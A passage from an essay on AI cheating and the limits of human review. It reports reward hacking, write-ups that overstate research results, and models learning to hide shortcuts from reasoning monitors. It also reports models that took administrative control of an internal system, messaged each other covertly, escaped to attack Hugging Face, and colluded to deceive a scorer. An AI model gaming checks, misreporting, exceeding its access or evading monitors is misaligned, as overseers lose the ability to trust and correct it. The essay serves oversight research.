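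OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, tied at 4.1%. These figures are imprecise. Opus 5.5's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap of 62 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

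This wide range suggests that capable models need not cheat often. Some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, and newer models sometimes cheat much less than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Developers can evidently reduce the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan's scenarios detect, as Greenblatt expected for problems that are easy to notice and measure.

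The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more than weaker ones. Rogero reports that Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also cheated more on the ImpossibleBench test, except among Claude models, but they cheated less on SpecBench. More capable models have more ways to cheat, but they can also complete more tasks honestly. The comparison depends partly on whether the tasks stay the same or get harder as the models improve. In one benchmark that Rogero describes, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

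Task difficulty matters for the argument that approval fails as systems improve. If researchers give every model the same tasks, cheating may fall simply because the tasks have become easy for newer models. People who use new models usually give them harder work, as Greenblatt did, and may see no drop in cheating.

### Research that experts checked

Research is a harder test than routine programming because a convincing report may contain a mistake that takes an expert days to find. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about safety research depends on such mistakes.

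*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups nevertheless overstated their results.

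Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had a human result to compare with. If a method gains two points where the human method gained ten, a reader can see that it achieved 20% of the human method's improvement, however impressive the write-up sounds. For a new problem, a reader has no such comparison and may have to judge the result mostly from the agent's own account.

Results on more ordinary work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. People who knew the work well could see that the models' output fell short, even when the models scored highly on standard tests.

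Exaggerated results undermine approval because they make weak research harder to distinguish from strong research. A poor result reported accurately does not cause this problem. If an agent reports that its method achieved 15% of what the human method did, the evaluator has learned something true. For now, experts with enough time and the right comparison can apparently still tell weak research from strong in the cases they have checked.

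### Penalising what a model writes down

Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many current models write out before they respond, which sometimes reveals cheating. In one set of tests that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the written reasoning. A developer who finds such a passage may be tempted to penalise it in training.

Rogero reports that if developers base part of a model's reward on a monitor of its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. In an invented example, a model takes 30 shortcuts in 100 tasks and openly discusses 20 of them. After training with a penalty for discussing them, it takes 28 shortcuts and discusses eight. Open mentions fall by 60%, but hidden shortcuts double from ten to 20, so anyone who counted only the open mentions would greatly overestimate the improvement.

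The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. Both earn the same reward because the penalty depends only on what the model writes.

Christiano proposed that an overseer should approve of an agent's internal steps as well as its actions. This is harder to carry out when the overseer relies on written reasoning, which records only some of the steps a network takes. Penalizing a step that appears in the reasoning can train the network to stop writing it down while still taking it.

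Developers can still read the reasoning without training on it, but they then have to fix the cheating another way, such as by making the task harder to exploit. They also have to resist rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks better, which will be most tempting when the reasoning contains something alarming and nobody knows how to remove the cause.

### Whether people can still review what models do

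In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the problem of outmatched evaluators had not really arrived yet. He wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. Some records were so long that help from an AI model was useful, but he said nothing the models did was fundamentally beyond human understanding.

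Hubinger expected this to change. When people can check a record of a model's behaviour and recognise a problem, they have a ground truth and can keep adjusting the training until the problem goes away. But a system smarter than its reviewers might do things too complex for them to understand, with faults too subtle for them to catch, so they would no longer know whether an adjustment had worked.

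Much of what happened in 2026 fits this assessment. Greenblatt recognised the unfinished rewrite once he looked into it, and he wrote that even a little scrutiny exposed the blatant cheating he had seen. Epoch AI's researchers could see how far the models' training methods fell short of the human one. The user with the invented design decisions needed no special knowledge to see what was wrong.

But an understandable record is of little use if nobody looks at it. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during their training in 2026. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrative control. OpenAI did not know until the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through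 the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. At one minute per message, a person would need almost 1,200 hours to read them all, or about seven months of full-time work. An individual message may be easy to understand, but it is hard to know before the attack which ones to read.

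Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the model abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published their article, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Rogero, METR had already decided in June that its results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not a robust measure of the model's abilities, because the model had cheated more often than any other public model on the same tests.

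Hubinger's claim therefore still seems mostly right about individual actions, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2025. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on an agent's long project is much like the client who looks at the sockets. He could understand a fault if someone showed it to him, but he has to decide whether to approve the work before anyone has.

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, so they are an obvious way to handle the volume. Greenblatt's experience suggests that they only partly solve the problem, because they often rely on descriptions written by the models whose work they are reviewing. People who look only at what an AI reviewer flags will also miss any problems it misses.

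### Errors that nobody caught

Someone caught every failure described here. OpenAI noticed the flattery, Greenblatt checked the rewrite, and a crash exposed the activity in OpenAI's software system. If an evaluator approved bad work and no one checked it again, the work would be recorded as a success.

For a count such as Transluce's, if we ignore false alarms,

observed rate = true rate × share of cases that the reviewers catch.

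An observed rate of 1.8% means a true rate of 2% if reviewers catch nine cases in ten, 3.6% if they catch half, and 18% if they catch one in ten. We cannot tell from the count alone which is right. Similarly, a falling rate may mean that models make fewer errors or that reviewers catch a smaller share of them. For instance, if a model learns to stop writing about its shortcuts, reviewers who rely on its written reasoning will count fewer shortcuts even if the model takes just as many.

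A collection of examples may exaggerate how often ordinary users meet these problems, even though it leaves out the errors nobody saw. People are more likely to write about a striking failure than about a task that went well, and researchers who look for cheating choose tasks on which they expect to find it.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases reviewers missed by comparing what two of them found. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same sessions. The first finds 20 misleading reports, and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore caught half of the first reviewer's cases. If the two work independently and every case is equally easy to spot, the second reviewer probably caught about half of all the cases, so there are about 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different cases, which leaves about five that both missed.

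The estimate is too low when the reviewers share a blind spot. If there were 100 more misleading reports that would convince both reviewers, neither list would change, and the method would still estimate 30 when the true number was 130. Two AI judges from similar models, or two people who trust the same kind of confident write-up, could easily miss the same reports.

Developers can test for blind spots by planting faults in finished work and counting how many the reviewers find. Epoch AI's comparison with a human result serves a similar purpose, because the researchers knew in advance what a good answer could achieve. But people can plant only the faults they can think of. A reviewer who finds all of them may still miss a fault that training has selected because reviewers tend to accept it.
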